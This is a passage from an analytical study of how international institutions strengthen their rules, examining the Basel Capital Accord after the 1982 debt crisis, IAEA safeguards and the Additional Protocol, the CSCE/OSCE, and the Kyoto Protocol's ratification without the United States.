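Members of the Committee knew about country risk, the danger that led to the next crisis. This is the risk that borrowers throughout a country will stop paying their foreign debts, for example because the government has run out of dollars. The historian Alexis Drach found in *Supervisors against Regulation?* (2020) that the Committee discussed country risk from 1976 to 1982 without reaching a major decision. It did send out a questionnaire on how banks judged the risk. A Belgian delegate reported in 1981 that the questionnaire had been very useful in focusing talks with Belgian banks, and that the banks were interested in the results.

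The Basel Committee's members had plenty of expertise. In *Basel banking supervisors and the construction of an international standard-setter institution*, Drach (2018) counts 127 people who attended between 1975 and 1987 and traces the careers of 50 of them. All were senior officers at home, most had trained in law or economics, and their authority came mainly from years of practical supervision. But the founders had wanted them to get to know one another and exchange ideas, and had no plan to harmonise national rules. The Committee had what Drach calls a "club-like dimension", with dinners hosted by the chairman and occasional meetings outside Basel.

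This is good evidence that expert knowledge of a danger is not enough to strengthen an international body. It is weaker evidence against secretariats, because nearly all the participants worked for national authorities and only seven of the 127 came from the Bank for International Settlements. A large permanent staff with its own budget might have pressed harder. Supervisors also had reasons to hold back, since a country that acted alone to limit its banks' foreign lending would have lost the business to competitors.

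### Mexico and the price of the rescue

In August 1982 the Mexican government announced that it could not keep up the payments on its foreign debt, and other Latin American governments soon had the same trouble. According to Oatley's *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*, the nine largest American banks had loans to Mexico, Argentina and Brazil equal to 140% of their capital. A bank's capital is roughly the money its owners have put in or left in the business, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. A 30% loss on those loans would have cost the nine banks 42% of their capital.

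Some banks were more exposed than this average suggests. Among the dozen largest, loans to five heavily indebted Latin American countries ranged from 83% to 263% of capital. A 38% loss on these loans would have wiped out the most exposed bank's capital.

The American government wanted the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to lend to the debtor countries so that they could keep paying the banks. The IMF needed 47% more resources to do this, including $8.4 billion from the United States, and Congress had to approve the American share. Many members of Congress disliked that public money would help banks out of their own bad loans. They agreed to pay but demanded stricter regulation in return.

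The result was the International Lending Supervision Act of November 1983, which required American regulators to set minimum capital levels for banks. It also directed the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary to encourage other major banking countries to maintain and, where appropriate, strengthen their banks' capital. The second provision was a response to complaints from American bankers that higher requirements at home would put them at a disadvantage against foreign banks, especially Japanese ones.

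American regulators had started to return to capital ratios before Mexico's announcement. In December 1981 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued numerical guidelines for most of the banks they supervised, but they exempted the 17 largest multinational banks. They extended the minimum to these banks, which mattered most internationally, only in June 1983, after the debt crisis had begun.

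### Three years of stalemate

Paul Volcker, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, took the issue to the governors in Basel in 1984. He suggested that every bank should have capital worth at least 5% of its total assets. The governors rejected the idea, but they gave the Committee a mandate to work on bringing capital standards closer together. Basel III, the rules that followed the 2008 crisis, eventually included a simple ratio of the kind Volcker had suggested.

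The mandate changed the Committee itself. Drach reports that the governors let its chairman, by then Peter Cooke of the Bank of England, make recommendations that some members did not support. They also reshaped the secretariat to add expertise in supervision and help with the growing technical work. The initiative came from Volcker, the dominant power's central banker, and the staff grew because he wanted something from it, not because it widened its own remit.

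Weeks later, in May 1984, Continental Illinois, one of the ten largest American banks, suffered a run by large depositors, many of them foreign. It had bought many bad oil and gas loans from a small bank in Oklahoma. The American authorities rescued it and protected all its depositors, which showed that taxpayers stood behind the largest banks. The chairman's message that Drach cites for the new mandate is dated 26 March 1984, before the run, so Continental should not be counted among the causes of the Basel talks.

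The Continental crisis did not break the stalemate that followed either. Japan, France and Germany opposed the attempt to harmonise capital standards, and members disagreed about what counted as capital. British supervisors treated subordinated debt, which a failing bank repays only after its depositors and other ordinary creditors, as comparable to shareholders' money. Swiss banks had for decades counted hidden reserves, which were profits set aside but not published. Each country's definition made its own banks look better capitalised, so the choice of a common definition would affect which countries' banks had to raise money.

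The Committee used the time to measure large banks' capital under several definitions. It could also draw on the work of an EC committee, on which at least eight European members of the Basel Committee sat at some time. The EC committee had already designed a ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets, with weights of 0%, 20% and 100%, though only for observation and without a minimum. By the mid-1980s, the negotiators had a method and the data to apply it, which largely completed the third step of the crisis theory.

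The United States and Britain broke the deadlock in January 1987 by announcing their own agreement on a common definition of capital, on risk weights, and on including commitments that don't appear on a bank's balance sheet, such as guarantees. Japan joined later that year. The rest of the Committee now faced the prospect that three countries with some of the most important financial centres would apply a standard the others had not helped to write. The Committee agreed on a common framework in December 1987.

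The worldwide stock market crash that October probably did not bring about the agreement, although the agreement followed within two months. The Americans and British had published the main elements nine months before the crash, and the Accord dealt mainly with loans that borrowers fail to repay.

After a consultation, the Basle Committee issued the final text of *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* in July 1988. Its stated aims were to make the international banking system sounder and to reduce unfair competition between banks of different countries. It stated what national supervisors "intend to implement", so obligation was still low, but precision had risen a great deal. Governments made the standard binding on banks through their own laws, and more than 100 countries eventually adopted it.

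### The 8 per cent rule on a small loan book

The 1988 Accord requires a bank to hold capital worth at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets. To calculate its risk-weighted assets, the bank multiplies the value of each asset by a weight that depends on the type of borrower and adds up the results. Suppose a bank has $1,000 million in assets. The OECD in the table is an organisation of mostly rich countries.

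| Asset | Amount ($ million) | Weight | Risk-weighted amount ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds of OECD governments | 300 | 0% | 0 |
| Loans to OECD banks | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| Home mortgages | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| Loans to companies | 300 | 100% | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 440 |

The bank needs 8% of $440 million, or $35.2 million. At least half must be core capital, which consists of shareholders' money and published reserves. The rest can be supplementary capital, such as hidden reserves or subordinated debt. The Committee settled the quarrel over definitions by letting each country's favourite item count, but only up to a limit.

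If the bank sells $100 million of government bonds and lends the money to companies, its risk-weighted assets rise to $540 million and it needs $43.2 million of capital. Under Volcker's 5% ratio, it would have needed $50 million both before and after the change. The Basle Committee preferred weights partly because a simple ratio discourages banks from holding safe assets, which earn less but require as much capital.

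A bank that falls short has to raise capital or reduce its risk-weighted assets. If this bank had only $30 million of capital, its ratio would be 6.8%. It could raise another $5.2 million or cut its risk-weighted assets to $375 million, for instance by replacing $65 million of company loans with government bonds.

The weights were crude. A loan to a very safe company needed as much capital as a loan to an indebted start-up, which paid more interest. Banks therefore had a reason to choose the riskier borrower within each category. They could also package their best loans as securities and sell them, which reduced the capital they needed but left them holding the weaker loans. Oatley cites a Federal Reserve estimate that securities used in this sort of avoidance equalled more than 25% of total assets at the ten largest American banks.

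More surprisingly, the rule does little to prevent the mistake that caused the debt crisis, lending too much to a few countries. The Accord put foreign-currency loans to governments outside the OECD, including Mexico's at the time, in the same 100% category as company loans. The bank in the example could therefore replace all its company loans with loans to Mexico and still meet the 8% rule, with an exposure to one country of eight and a half times its capital. In 1982, the worst American exposures to five countries were less than three times capital. The Committee listed concentration among the risks it left to national supervisors.

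The 8% figure also reflected the capital banks already held. Charles Goodhart, the Committee's historian, thinks it "emerged naturally" because most banks' ratios were between 7% and 10%. Drach found earlier suggestions of 10% in 1985 and 9% in 1987. At those levels, French and Japanese banks would have been short of capital, and American and British banks would have needed to count subordinated debt to pass. Nobody seems to have based the standard on an estimate of the capital needed to cover losses in a crisis like that of 1982.

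### Did Washington export the cost?

The Accord fits the crisis so loosely that it may have another explanation. Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue that American politicians proposed an international standard to solve a problem at home. Voters wanted Congress to make the banks pay for their rescue, and the banks said that higher capital requirements would lose them business. An international rule let Congress satisfy the voters and spare American banks much of the competitive damage, because their Japanese rivals would have to raise capital too. On this reading, the Accord moved income from Japanese to American banks and offered no joint gains.

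Suppose depositors want 5% interest and shareholders want a 15% return. A bank that funds a $100 loan with $4 of capital and $96 of deposits pays $5.40 a year for the money. With $8 of capital and $92 of deposits, it pays $5.80. The bank with less capital can undercut its rival by up to 0.4 percentage points, which is a lot on a loan to a large company that can shop around. Japanese banks did have much lower capital ratios than American ones, and by the 1980s they held about an eighth of American banking assets.

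Oatley and Nabors also argue that the others agreed only after the United States used its financial market power to remove the status quo as an option. Once London and New York had a common standard, a foreign bank that wanted to do business in both could no longer keep to its old national rules. The Americans and Europeans later used the same go-it-alone power to conclude the Uruguay Round.

The argument explains the timing of the final agreement well, but "no joint gains" is an overstatement. Herstatt's failure had shown that one country's weak bank can hurt banks elsewhere, so other countries gained something from better-capitalised Japanese banks. Many European governments also wanted stronger banks and common European rules for their own reasons, as Drach argues in a longer study that *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation* summarises. The EC was drafting its own solvency ratio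 at the same time. A theory about Congress also cannot explain why the Bank of England was willing to be a joint sponsor.

Japan won a concession too. Japanese banks owned many company shares that they had bought long before at much lower prices. The Accord let banks count 45% of the unrealised gains on such shares as supplementary capital. A bank that had paid $100 million for shares now worth $300 million could add $90 million, if it had at least that much core capital. The concession made the standard much easier for Japanese banks to meet while share prices were high. It helped far less once the Tokyo market fell, losing more than half its value between the end of 1989 and the end of 1992, the deadline for meeting the standard.

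Defenders of the crisis theory can fairly reply to Oatley and Nabors that Congress could demand something in return for the rescue only because the banks needed one. Without the debt crisis there would have been no $8.4 billion request, and the largest American banks would probably have kept resisting higher capital requirements. Competition from Japan alone gave them no reason to ask for an 8% minimum, since they could just as well have asked Washington to let them hold as little capital as their competitors held.

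The reply shows that the two explanations are compatible. The crisis created demand for stricter rules in the United States, and American market power spread that demand abroad. But the reply also exposes a weakness in the crisis theory, because the crisis had its effect through one country's legislature. French and Japanese banks had also lent to Latin America, but their governments did not conclude from the crisis that they needed a common capital standard.

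### Six years from shock to rule

Almost six years passed between Mexico's announcement and the Accord. They divide up very unevenly.

| Period | Months |
|---|---|
| Mexico's announcement (August 1982) to the American lending act (November 1983) | 15 |
| The act to the Committee's new mandate (March 1984) | 4 |
| The mandate to the US–UK deal (January 1987) | 34 |
| The deal to the Committee's agreement (December 1987) | 11 |
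| The agreement to the final Accord (July 1988) | 7 |

The first 19 months seem to fit the crisis theory. A shock led Congress to blame lax regulation, and a new law and a new international mandate followed quickly. The next 34 months do not fit it. Attention to the original shock should have faded, and a new shock, the failure of Continental Illinois, did not persuade Japan, France or Germany to drop their opposition. They dropped it after the Americans and British had acted.

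Debtors were still negotiating with their banks in 1987, and a long crisis can keep a policy window open for longer than Kingdon expected. But the debt crisis had already lasted four years without producing agreement, so it does not explain why agreement came in the fifth. Brazil's suspension of interest payments on much of its debt does not explain the timing either, because it came in February 1987, a month after the US–UK deal.

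The crisis may even have delayed the rule. In 1982 the largest American banks could not have met a demanding standard that made them recognise their Latin American losses. Regulators let them keep many of the loans on their books at close to full value while they rebuilt their capital. A crisis can make the need for a rule clear but also leave firms too weak to comply with it. The Accord gave banks until the end of 1992 to comply.

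The 1983 act probably did more than public attention to keep the issue alive. Congress passed it amid that year's anger, while Kingdon's window was open. The act gave American regulators a standing legal duty, so they had to keep pursuing higher capital after the window had closed and Congress had moved on to other things.

The debt crisis, though not sufficient, was therefore probably necessary for the Accord, at least in the form and decade in which it appeared, because it is hard to find another source for the American demand. Without the crisis, supervisors might have produced something like the EC's earlier work. By 1980 the EC's supervisors had risk weights and four separate ratios, but they used them only for observation.

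## The case for expert secretariats, from nuclear accounting to intrusive inspection

The bank supervisors in Basel discussed country risk for six years without a major decision, but nearly all of them worked for national authorities. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, a common model in proposals for international control of AI, is a fairer test of what an expert staff can do. It has had a director general, a budget and a permanent secretariat since 1957. Until 1991 its inspectors mostly checked the nuclear material that governments declared. Over the next six years they gained much wider rights to look for what governments had hidden, and the secretariat wrote most of the proposals for these changes.

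### Where staff get their influence

Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore argue in *Rules for the World* (2004) that governments defer to international staff partly because the staff know more and partly because they appear to serve common rules instead of one country's interests. Staff can then shape how governments see a problem. Economists at the International Monetary Fund, for example, developed a model that traced a country's payments deficit to domestic credit growth. Anyone who accepted this diagnosis found it hard to deny the Fund a say in its borrowers' budgets. Staff also gain influence by controlling drafts, because delegates who arrive without a text of their own end up bargaining over the staff's.

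Barnett and Finnemore also describe staff who hold their own organisation back. In 1994, UN officials were so attached to neutrality that they did not press for intervention against the genocide in Rwanda.

Tana Johnson finds in *Organizational Progeny* (2014) that officials from existing organisations often help to design new ones, and that governments then have fewer means of controlling the new bodies. This partly answers the objection that a body's own staff can't have brought about its first secretariat.

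*Managers of Global Change* (Biermann and Siebenhüner, 2009) distinguishes three kinds of influence that environmental secretariats can have. Staff have cognitive influence when they change what governments know or believe, normative influence when they shape the negotiation of rules, and executive influence when they help countries carry out the rules. The secretariats in the book have similar mandates and legal positions but differ widely in influence. For example, the tiny ozone secretariat had a good deal of influence, while the climate secretariat had little.

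A strong legal position does not make staff ambitious either. In *Means of Bureaucratic Influence*, Bauer, Eckhard and colleagues compared nine secretariats and found no clear link between formal autonomy and informal style. Formal autonomy includes an independent income and the right to put items on the agenda, while informal style ranges from waiting for instructions to pushing their own policies.

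### Three members on a line

How far staff can go also depends on how members make decisions. Suppose three governments want inspections at levels 4, 6 and 9 on a scale of intrusiveness from 0 to 10, and each likes an outcome less the further it is from its preferred level. The staff want inspections to be as intrusive as possible. They start a new practice, which the members can then replace with another.

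If only a unanimous vote can reverse the staff, any practice from 4 to 9 survives. At 8, for example, the members at 4 and 6 want something milder, but the member at 9 refuses. The members reverse the staff only outside that range. They all prefer 9 to 10, for instance, so the staff choose 9.

Under majority rule, the staff's choice stands only if it is 6. If the staff choose 8, the members at 4 and 6 vote to replace it with 6. If the staff choose 5, the members at 6 and 9 do the same. No majority would replace 6, since only one member wants less and only one wants more.

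The result changes when staff need permission before they act. Suppose the existing rule is at 4. If approval has to be unanimous, the member at 4 blocks every change. If a majority is enough and members must accept or reject the staff's draft without changes, the staff can get almost to 8, because the member at 6 is two points from the existing rule and accepts anything closer than that. If members can amend the draft, they bring it back to 6.

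| | Unanimity | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Staff act first and members can reverse them | Anything from 4 to 9 | 6 |
| Staff need approval, members can't amend | 4 | Just under 8 |
| Staff need approval, members can amend | 4 | 6 |

A consensus rule therefore protects staff who already have authority to act, but obstructs those who need new authority. The example leaves out informal pressure. A government that pays a large share of the budget can make staff regret a decision that no formal vote would overturn, and staff who expect this will be more careful. The example also treats members' preferences as fixed, although staff with good evidence can change them.

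The IAEA's policy-making Board of Governors has 35 members and usually seeks consensus, though it can decide most questions by majority. The agency's staff therefore had good reason to find out how much they could do under their existing authority.

### Inspectors who checked the books

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970 obliges countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, the Agency's system of reports and inspections, on all nuclear material in peaceful use. A model agreement that the Board approved in 1971 set out how this would work, mainly through accounting. If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships out 30 kg, it should hold 110 kg at the end. If inspectors can find only 102 kg, the missing 8 kg is about what the IAEA considers enough for one bomb.

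Nuclear accounting works well for recorded material, but it can't detect material that a government never recorded. Inspectors on routine visits could go only to agreed "strategic points" inside declared plants. Governments did not have to report research and manufacturing that involved no nuclear material. They had to submit the design of a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so a country could almost finish building one in secret without breaking its agreement.

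Iraq took advantage of nearly all of this. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers in Iraq, and they found a large weapons programme. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) reports that much of it had been close to the inspectors. The Tuwaitha research centre had three declared facilities, and Iraqi scientists separated plutonium and tested uranium enrichment equipment in other buildings on the same site. Iraq had also produced more than 100 tons of uranium concentrate domestically, which was not pure enough to fall under the reporting rules.

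The rules were only part of the problem, because the Agency also made little use of the powers it had. The model agreement gave it the right and the duty to ensure that safeguards covered "all" such material, and the drafters had rejected a proposal to limit inspections to what a government reported. The agreement also allowed special inspections at undeclared places when the usual information was not adequate. But the Agency came to see special inspections as confrontational. Before 1993 it had carried out only one, at the request of a new Romanian government that wanted to clear up its predecessor's activities.

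Staff therefore had a strong power for two decades and hardly used it, which fits poorly with the view that secretariats naturally widen their mandates. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that the Agency may have assumed national intelligence services would warn it about secret programmes. In the year before the war, several governments were intercepting Iraq's purchases for uranium centrifuges but did not give the Agency that evidence.

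### What Blix could do without a new treaty

Hans Blix, the Swedish lawyer who led the IAEA from 1981 to 1997, started asking for more power soon after the discoveries. In 1991 he told the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the inspection system needed "sharper teeth". He wanted more information, access to suspicious places and a direct line to the Security Council.

That November the staff sent the Board their first paper, in which they wrote that the existing agreements already allowed special inspections at undeclared sites and that Blix intended to use them. This was a clever way to start because the Board did not have to grant anything. In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the right, though it expected such inspections "only... on rare occasions". Its decision left out the paper's passage on intelligence from member governments, which some members strongly opposed. Germany and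 Belgium objected to the omission, and the German delegate said that Blix had the authority to use any information he received, whatever its source. The decision did not forbid this, so Blix could act on the German reading.

At the same meeting, the Board called on governments to report new plants as soon as they decided to build them. Several governments had objected that early designs were too vague or too expensive to report, so the staff had revised the proposal to let the details follow in stages.

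A third proposal fared worse. In January 1992 the staff asked for reports on the production and trade of nuclear material and sensitive equipment, and proposed that inspectors check that equipment had arrived and was still being used as declared. Members thought the checks would be costly and of doubtful value. By 1993 the plan had shrunk to a voluntary scheme without routine verification, and it no longer covered production or imports of equipment.

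The dispute over which equipment to list shows how much staff neutrality helped. The United States wanted to use lists that groups of nuclear exporting countries had drawn up for themselves. Mexico said this would endorse the rules of a small group with no regard for importers. The staff based their own list on the exporters' lists but left out the groups' names. Developing countries noticed, and accepted the staff's list on two conditions: that using the exporters' lists did not mean approving of the groups, and that the Board must approve any later changes.

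### Satellite pictures of North Korea

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. Its government declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, all in a single operation, but the IAEA's samples, including dust wiped from equipment in the plant, indicated several operations. The Agency found this contradiction through its own inspections, though it probably needed help analyzing the samples. Only intelligence services had used this technique before the Agency first tried it in Iraq after the Gulf War, and the Agency did not open its own clean laboratory for such samples until 1996.

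The United States then supplied satellite images of two structures near the plant that looked like disguised stores of radioactive waste. Samples of the waste could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had made. North Korea refused access, saying the sites were military, and Blix formally requested a special inspection.

His staff showed the American images to the Board in February 1993. Rosenthal and colleagues write that governors were "stunned to silence". The Agency had previously avoided outside intelligence, and a year earlier the Board had failed to agree on a sentence about it. Now the Board declared without a vote that the access was essential and urgent. North Korea refused again and threatened to leave the NPT, and on 1 April the Board reported it to the Security Council.

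The Council could not make North Korea comply either. In 1994, Washington negotiated a freeze of the plant directly with North Korea. Blix had revived the special inspection as a legal right, but when he invoked it against North Korea, the country never let the inspectors in.

### Dividing the reforms in two

In September 1992 Blix asked a standing group of safeguards experts from member countries to re-examine the whole system. They recommended environmental sampling, more use of public information and wider access. The Board wanted to know what these measures would cost and whether they were legal, so in late 1993 the secretariat set up a small team to find out. The project was called Programme 93+2 because it was due to finish in two years, in time for the 1995 conference on whether to extend the NPT, as the Acronym Institute explains.

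The legal question was the most delicate. In February 1995 the staff gave the Board two readings of the existing agreements. The broad one held that the Agency's duty to check for undeclared material implied whatever powers it needed, while the narrow one required the agreements to spell out each power. Spain leaned towards the broad reading and suggested the Board could adopt it in a declaration. Egypt preferred the narrow one, and France, speaking for the EU, said that measures beyond the agreements needed each government's explicit consent.

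The secretariat did not side with Spain. It replied that it should not read more authority into the agreements than they clearly implied, as Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010) report in the second volume of the *Review*. Each agreement was a bilateral treaty, so the Agency couldn't reinterpret it alone, and governments could later withdraw any voluntary permission. This restraint was probably wise. The WTO's Appellate Body filled gaps in its treaties more freely and lost the support of its most powerful member.

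In May 1995 the staff divided the measures into two parts. Part 1 contained the measures they thought they could already take, and Part 2 contained those that needed new law. The Board "took note" of their plan to begin Part 1, so it did not have to approve each measure. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1996), the Agency expected to have trained about 100 inspectors to take environmental samples by September 1996 and was testing inspections without notice. Governments could still be slow to help. By the end of July, the Agency had received only 25 replies to a questionnaire for 59 states and two regional systems.

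| | Practice before 1991 | Under existing authority, 1992–95 | Under the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where inspectors go | Agreed points in declared plants | The same, sometimes without notice, plus rare special inspections | Any building on a declared nuclear site, and other places to settle a question |
| New plants | Design up to 180 days before nuclear material arrives | Notice from the decision to build | Also general plans for the next ten years |
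| Environmental samples | Not in use | Wherever inspectors already had access | Also at other locations |
| Other information | Little beyond declared material | Public sources, members' intelligence, closed plants | Mines, research without nuclear material, manufacture and export of listed equipment |

Part 2 became the Model Additional Protocol, a standard text for a second treaty between the Agency and each government. The secretariat wrote the first three complete drafts between November 1995 and May 1996. The chairman of a committee open to all IAEA members wrote the next three, after delegates had gone through the text article by article. The committee finished in April 1997, and the Board approved its text unchanged the following month.

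Members were free to amend the staff's proposals and did so. The Protocol normally requires inspectors to give 24 hours' notice of a visit, or two hours if they are already on the site. A government can restrict what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets. If its constitution limits access to private property, it sometimes has to make only "every reasonable effort" to meet inspectors' requests. The Protocol requires reports of equipment exports, but not the systematic checks on trade that the staff had once proposed.

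### Who has accepted the Protocol

No government has to sign the Protocol, but one that brings it into force is legally bound by it. By March 2009, 85 countries without nuclear weapons had a Protocol in force. By the end of 2024, 137 of 188 did, or 73%, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Another 47 had only the older agreement, and four had neither. Nuclear Engineering International gives 136 for the year before, so growth has nearly stopped.

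Some of the countries outside the Additional Protocol have substantial nuclear programmes. At the end of 2024 Argentina, Brazil and Egypt had not signed it. Algeria signed in 2018 but had not brought its protocol into force, as the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) shows. According to Hiroshima for Peace, Brazil also opposes treating the Protocol as the standard for safeguards because it regards the Protocol as voluntary. South Africa has a protocol and would like every country to adopt one, but agrees that adoption should stay voluntary.

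Iran signed the Additional Protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the Protocol under its 2015 nuclear deal with the United States and other powers, which the United States left in May 2018. In February 2021, Iran told the IAEA that it would stop applying the Protocol, according to a timeline by KVIA.

The refusals are what we would expect from the three-member example when staff need approval and every government can veto its own obligations. The Agency can tell the public in which countries it lacks the tools to rule out undeclared nuclear material. It will not conclude that a country has none unless a protocol is in force there. This gives governments that care about their reputation a reason to join, but the pressure is weakest on those with the most to hide.

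### Would it have happened without Iraq or the United States?

The details of the Protocol reflect Iraq's influence. Iraq had used undeclared buildings next to inspected ones, so inspectors may now enter any building on a declared site. The rules had not covered the uranium concentrate Iraq produced itself, so governments now report their mines. The Protocol also covers the manufacture of centrifuge parts and the export of specialised equipment, both of which had helped the Iraqi programme. Its rules fit the gaps they were meant to close better than those of the Basel Accord, which left banks free to concentrate their loans in a single country.

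Rockwood, who negotiated the Protocol for the Agency, disputes the usual account in *Model Additional Protocol*, writing that the Protocol's origins predate the discovery of Iraq's programme. She is well placed to know, though as an insider she may give early staff discussions more weight than governments did. South Africa is another reason to think that some reform would have come without the Iraq discovery. It joined the NPT in July 1991 after years of running enrichment plants without safeguards, so the Agency had to find out whether its first declaration was complete. The South Africans let inspectors go where they wanted, and in 1993 disclosed that they had built and dismantled six bombs.

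Without the crisis over Iraq, the Agency's staff might still have won earlier access to design information and some environmental sampling, but a new treaty seems much less likely. Even after the crisis, India warned that the Agency would become "police on the prowl", and Germany feared it would look like an international police force. It is hard to see what other than the crisis would have persuaded industrial countries to open more of their own nuclear sites.

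American intelligence and money mattered. Inspectors in Iraq used intelligence from member governments to decide where to look, and Blix used American images to request access to two specific sites in North Korea. Without the images, the Agency would still have known that North Korea's declaration was false, but it would have had a much weaker case for a special inspection. The United States also pays roughly a quarter of the Agency's regular budget.

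American diplomacy was most important for the Protocol. The United States sent many messages to other governments and accepted all the Protocol's measures, although the NPT does not require countries with nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. Other countries had demanded that the burden not fall on them alone. Germany, which had a large nuclear industry, delayed until President Clinton telephoned Chancellor Kohl, according to the German researcher Oliver Meier, whom Rosenthal and colleagues cite. These efforts are good evidence that a dominant power sponsored the Protocol.

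Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that American leadership was "essential" and call the secretariat's support "a necessary underpinning". The US Department of Energy paid for their review, so it may give Washington too much credit. Still, the United States did not get everything it wanted. It strongly supported reports on dual-use equipment, which has both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, but the idea was dropped before the formal negotiation began.

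It is also unclear whether the staff were the first to ask for special inspections, which would be the best sign that they led the change. At the IAEA's General Conference in September 1991, two months before the secretariat's first paper, the American delegation called for special inspections of undeclared facilities. Blix had been urging reform too, so the idea probably came from several sources.

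The staff's own contribution is clearer in how the reforms came about. Staff tested the methods, separated the measures they could adopt at once from those that needed a treaty, and wrote texts that developing countries were willing to discuss. An American draft with the same content would probably have met more suspicion. The staff contributed most to the reforms made under existing authority, although Iraq prompted them. The Protocol also needed a sponsor that could change other governments' minds.

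### Inspections without a secretariat

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) acquired inspections before it had permanent staff. After the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, it existed as a series of meetings administered by the host country. The Act asked members to announce military manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops 21 days ahead. In the Stockholm Document of 1986, members lowered the threshold to 13,000 and doubled the notice to 42 days. They also agreed to accept up to three inspections a year, with no right of refusal, and to let inspectors in within 36 hours of a request.

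These commitments were politically, not legally, binding, but they were more precise than the old ones and gave outsiders real power to check compliance. The Soviet Union had resisted inspections on its territory for decades, and the agreement became possible when Mikhail Gorbachev accepted them. The inspectors were officers from other member countries. Governments could do the work themselves because counting tanks on an exercise takes less specialised knowledge than analysing plutonium dust.

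The Charter of Paris of November 1990 gave the CSCE its first permanent staff, in a small secretariat in Prague and offices in Vienna and Warsaw. With the Cold War over, members had new tasks for it, such as observing elections. In December 1994 they renamed it the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), effective January 1995. They declared that the new name did not change its status, and it has never had a founding treaty.

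Some OSCE staff widened their role once they were in place, including the High Commissioner on National Minorities, an office that members created in 1992 on a Dutch proposal. The first commissioner, Max van der Stoel, used his conflict-prevention brief to advise governments on citizenship and language laws, for example in Estonia and Latvia. The OSCE decides by consensus, so a government that disliked his advice could not narrow his mandate on its own.

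The same rule made the OSCE's field missions vulnerable, because their mandates expire unless every member agrees to renew them. The monitoring mission in Ukraine, which had reported on ceasefire violations since 2014, ended in March 2022 when Russia refused to extend it.

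## Can a body harden when the dominant power stands aside?

The WTO's tribunal, the Basel capital rules and the nuclear inspectors' Additional Protocol all had American backing. If such backing is necessary, rules should stay weak without it or collapse when the backer leaves. Critics of this view cite the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions. The United States rejected it in 2001, but it still took effect in 2005, with a committee that could rule against governments.

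The Kyoto Protocol is a counterexample, but a limited one. The United States helped write the text before rejecting it, the European Union then took over as sponsor, and some countries dropped out of the binding targets as soon as the first round ended.

### From an aim to a target

Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in May 1992, and it took effect in March 1994. The Convention is a binding treaty, but its main emissions provision only gave developed countries the aim of returning to their 1990 levels. President George H. W. Bush's administration had refused binding targets, and the loose wording kept its support. The United States then became the first industrialised country to ratify, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*. As with the GATT, the dominant power helped create the regime and also kept it soft.

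In 1995 the Convention's members agreed to negotiate targets for developed countries only. In the resulting *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (Centre for International Law, 1997), developed countries promised to cut their combined emissions to at least 5% below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012. Each had its own limit, set as a percentage of its 1990 emissions: 92% for the European Community, 93% for the United States, 94% for Canada and Japan, 100% for Russia and 108% for Australia.

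A government calculated its allowance by multiplying its 1990 emissions by this percentage and then by five. A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and had a limit of 94 percent could emit 470 million tonnes over the five years. It could emit more in some years than in others and buy unused allowances from other countries.

These rules scored high on obligation and precision but lower on delegation, because the Protocol left the procedure for non-compliance to a later meeting. It also required an amendment for any procedure with binding consequences, and an amendment binds only the governments that accept it.

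Emissions trading and the five-year average were largely American ideas, so the dominant power helped shape the binding targets. But the US Senate had voted 95–0 in July 1997 against any treaty that limited developed countries' emissions without also limiting those of developing countries. President Clinton signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never asked the Senate to approve it.

### Kyoto without Washington

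In March 2001 President George W. Bush told four senators that he opposed the Kyoto Protocol because it exempted "80 percent of the world", including China and India, and would seriously harm the American economy (The White House, *Text of a Letter from the President to Senators*, 2001).

The American refusal to ratify the Kyoto Protocol nearly kept it from taking effect. The treaty needed ratification by 55 countries, including developed countries that together accounted for at least 55% of the developed world's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had about 36% of those emissions and Russia about 17%. Without either country, the others could reach only 47%, so once the United States refused, Russia could block the treaty.

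The EU set out to win over the countries it still needed. At meetings in Bonn and Marrakesh in 2001, it accepted generous credits for the carbon that forests absorb, which Japan, Canada and Russia had demanded. Russia's credit for managed forests nearly doubled at Marrakesh. In May 2004 the EU settled its terms for Russia's entry into the WTO, and President Putin said the same day that Russia would speed up ratification. Russia ratified that November, and the Protocol took effect on 16 February 2005.

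If the EU acted as Kyoto's sponsor, the record should show a dated offer to Russia linked to trade, followed by a change in Russia's position, and it does. Putin denied a direct exchange, and Russia had other reasons to join, since its emissions had collapsed with Soviet industry and it had allowances to sell. Still, the EU had one of the world's two largest markets and used its political influence to support Kyoto for years. The case therefore shows that a body can harden without American sponsorship, but not that it can harden without any sponsor.

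### A committee that could rule against governments

The critics' best evidence is the compliance system, which governments agreed at Marrakesh after the United States had left. Part of the design dated from before the exit, when American negotiators had wanted strong penalties, but the remaining countries chose to keep it.

The UNFCCC's record of the Kyoto members' first meeting, in 2005, describes the compliance system. Teams of experts reviewed each developed country's reports and could refer problems to a Compliance Committee. One government could also refer another. The Committee had one branch of ten people to advise countries and another of ten, with legal experience, to decide whether a country had broken the rules. Members served as individuals, not as delegates.

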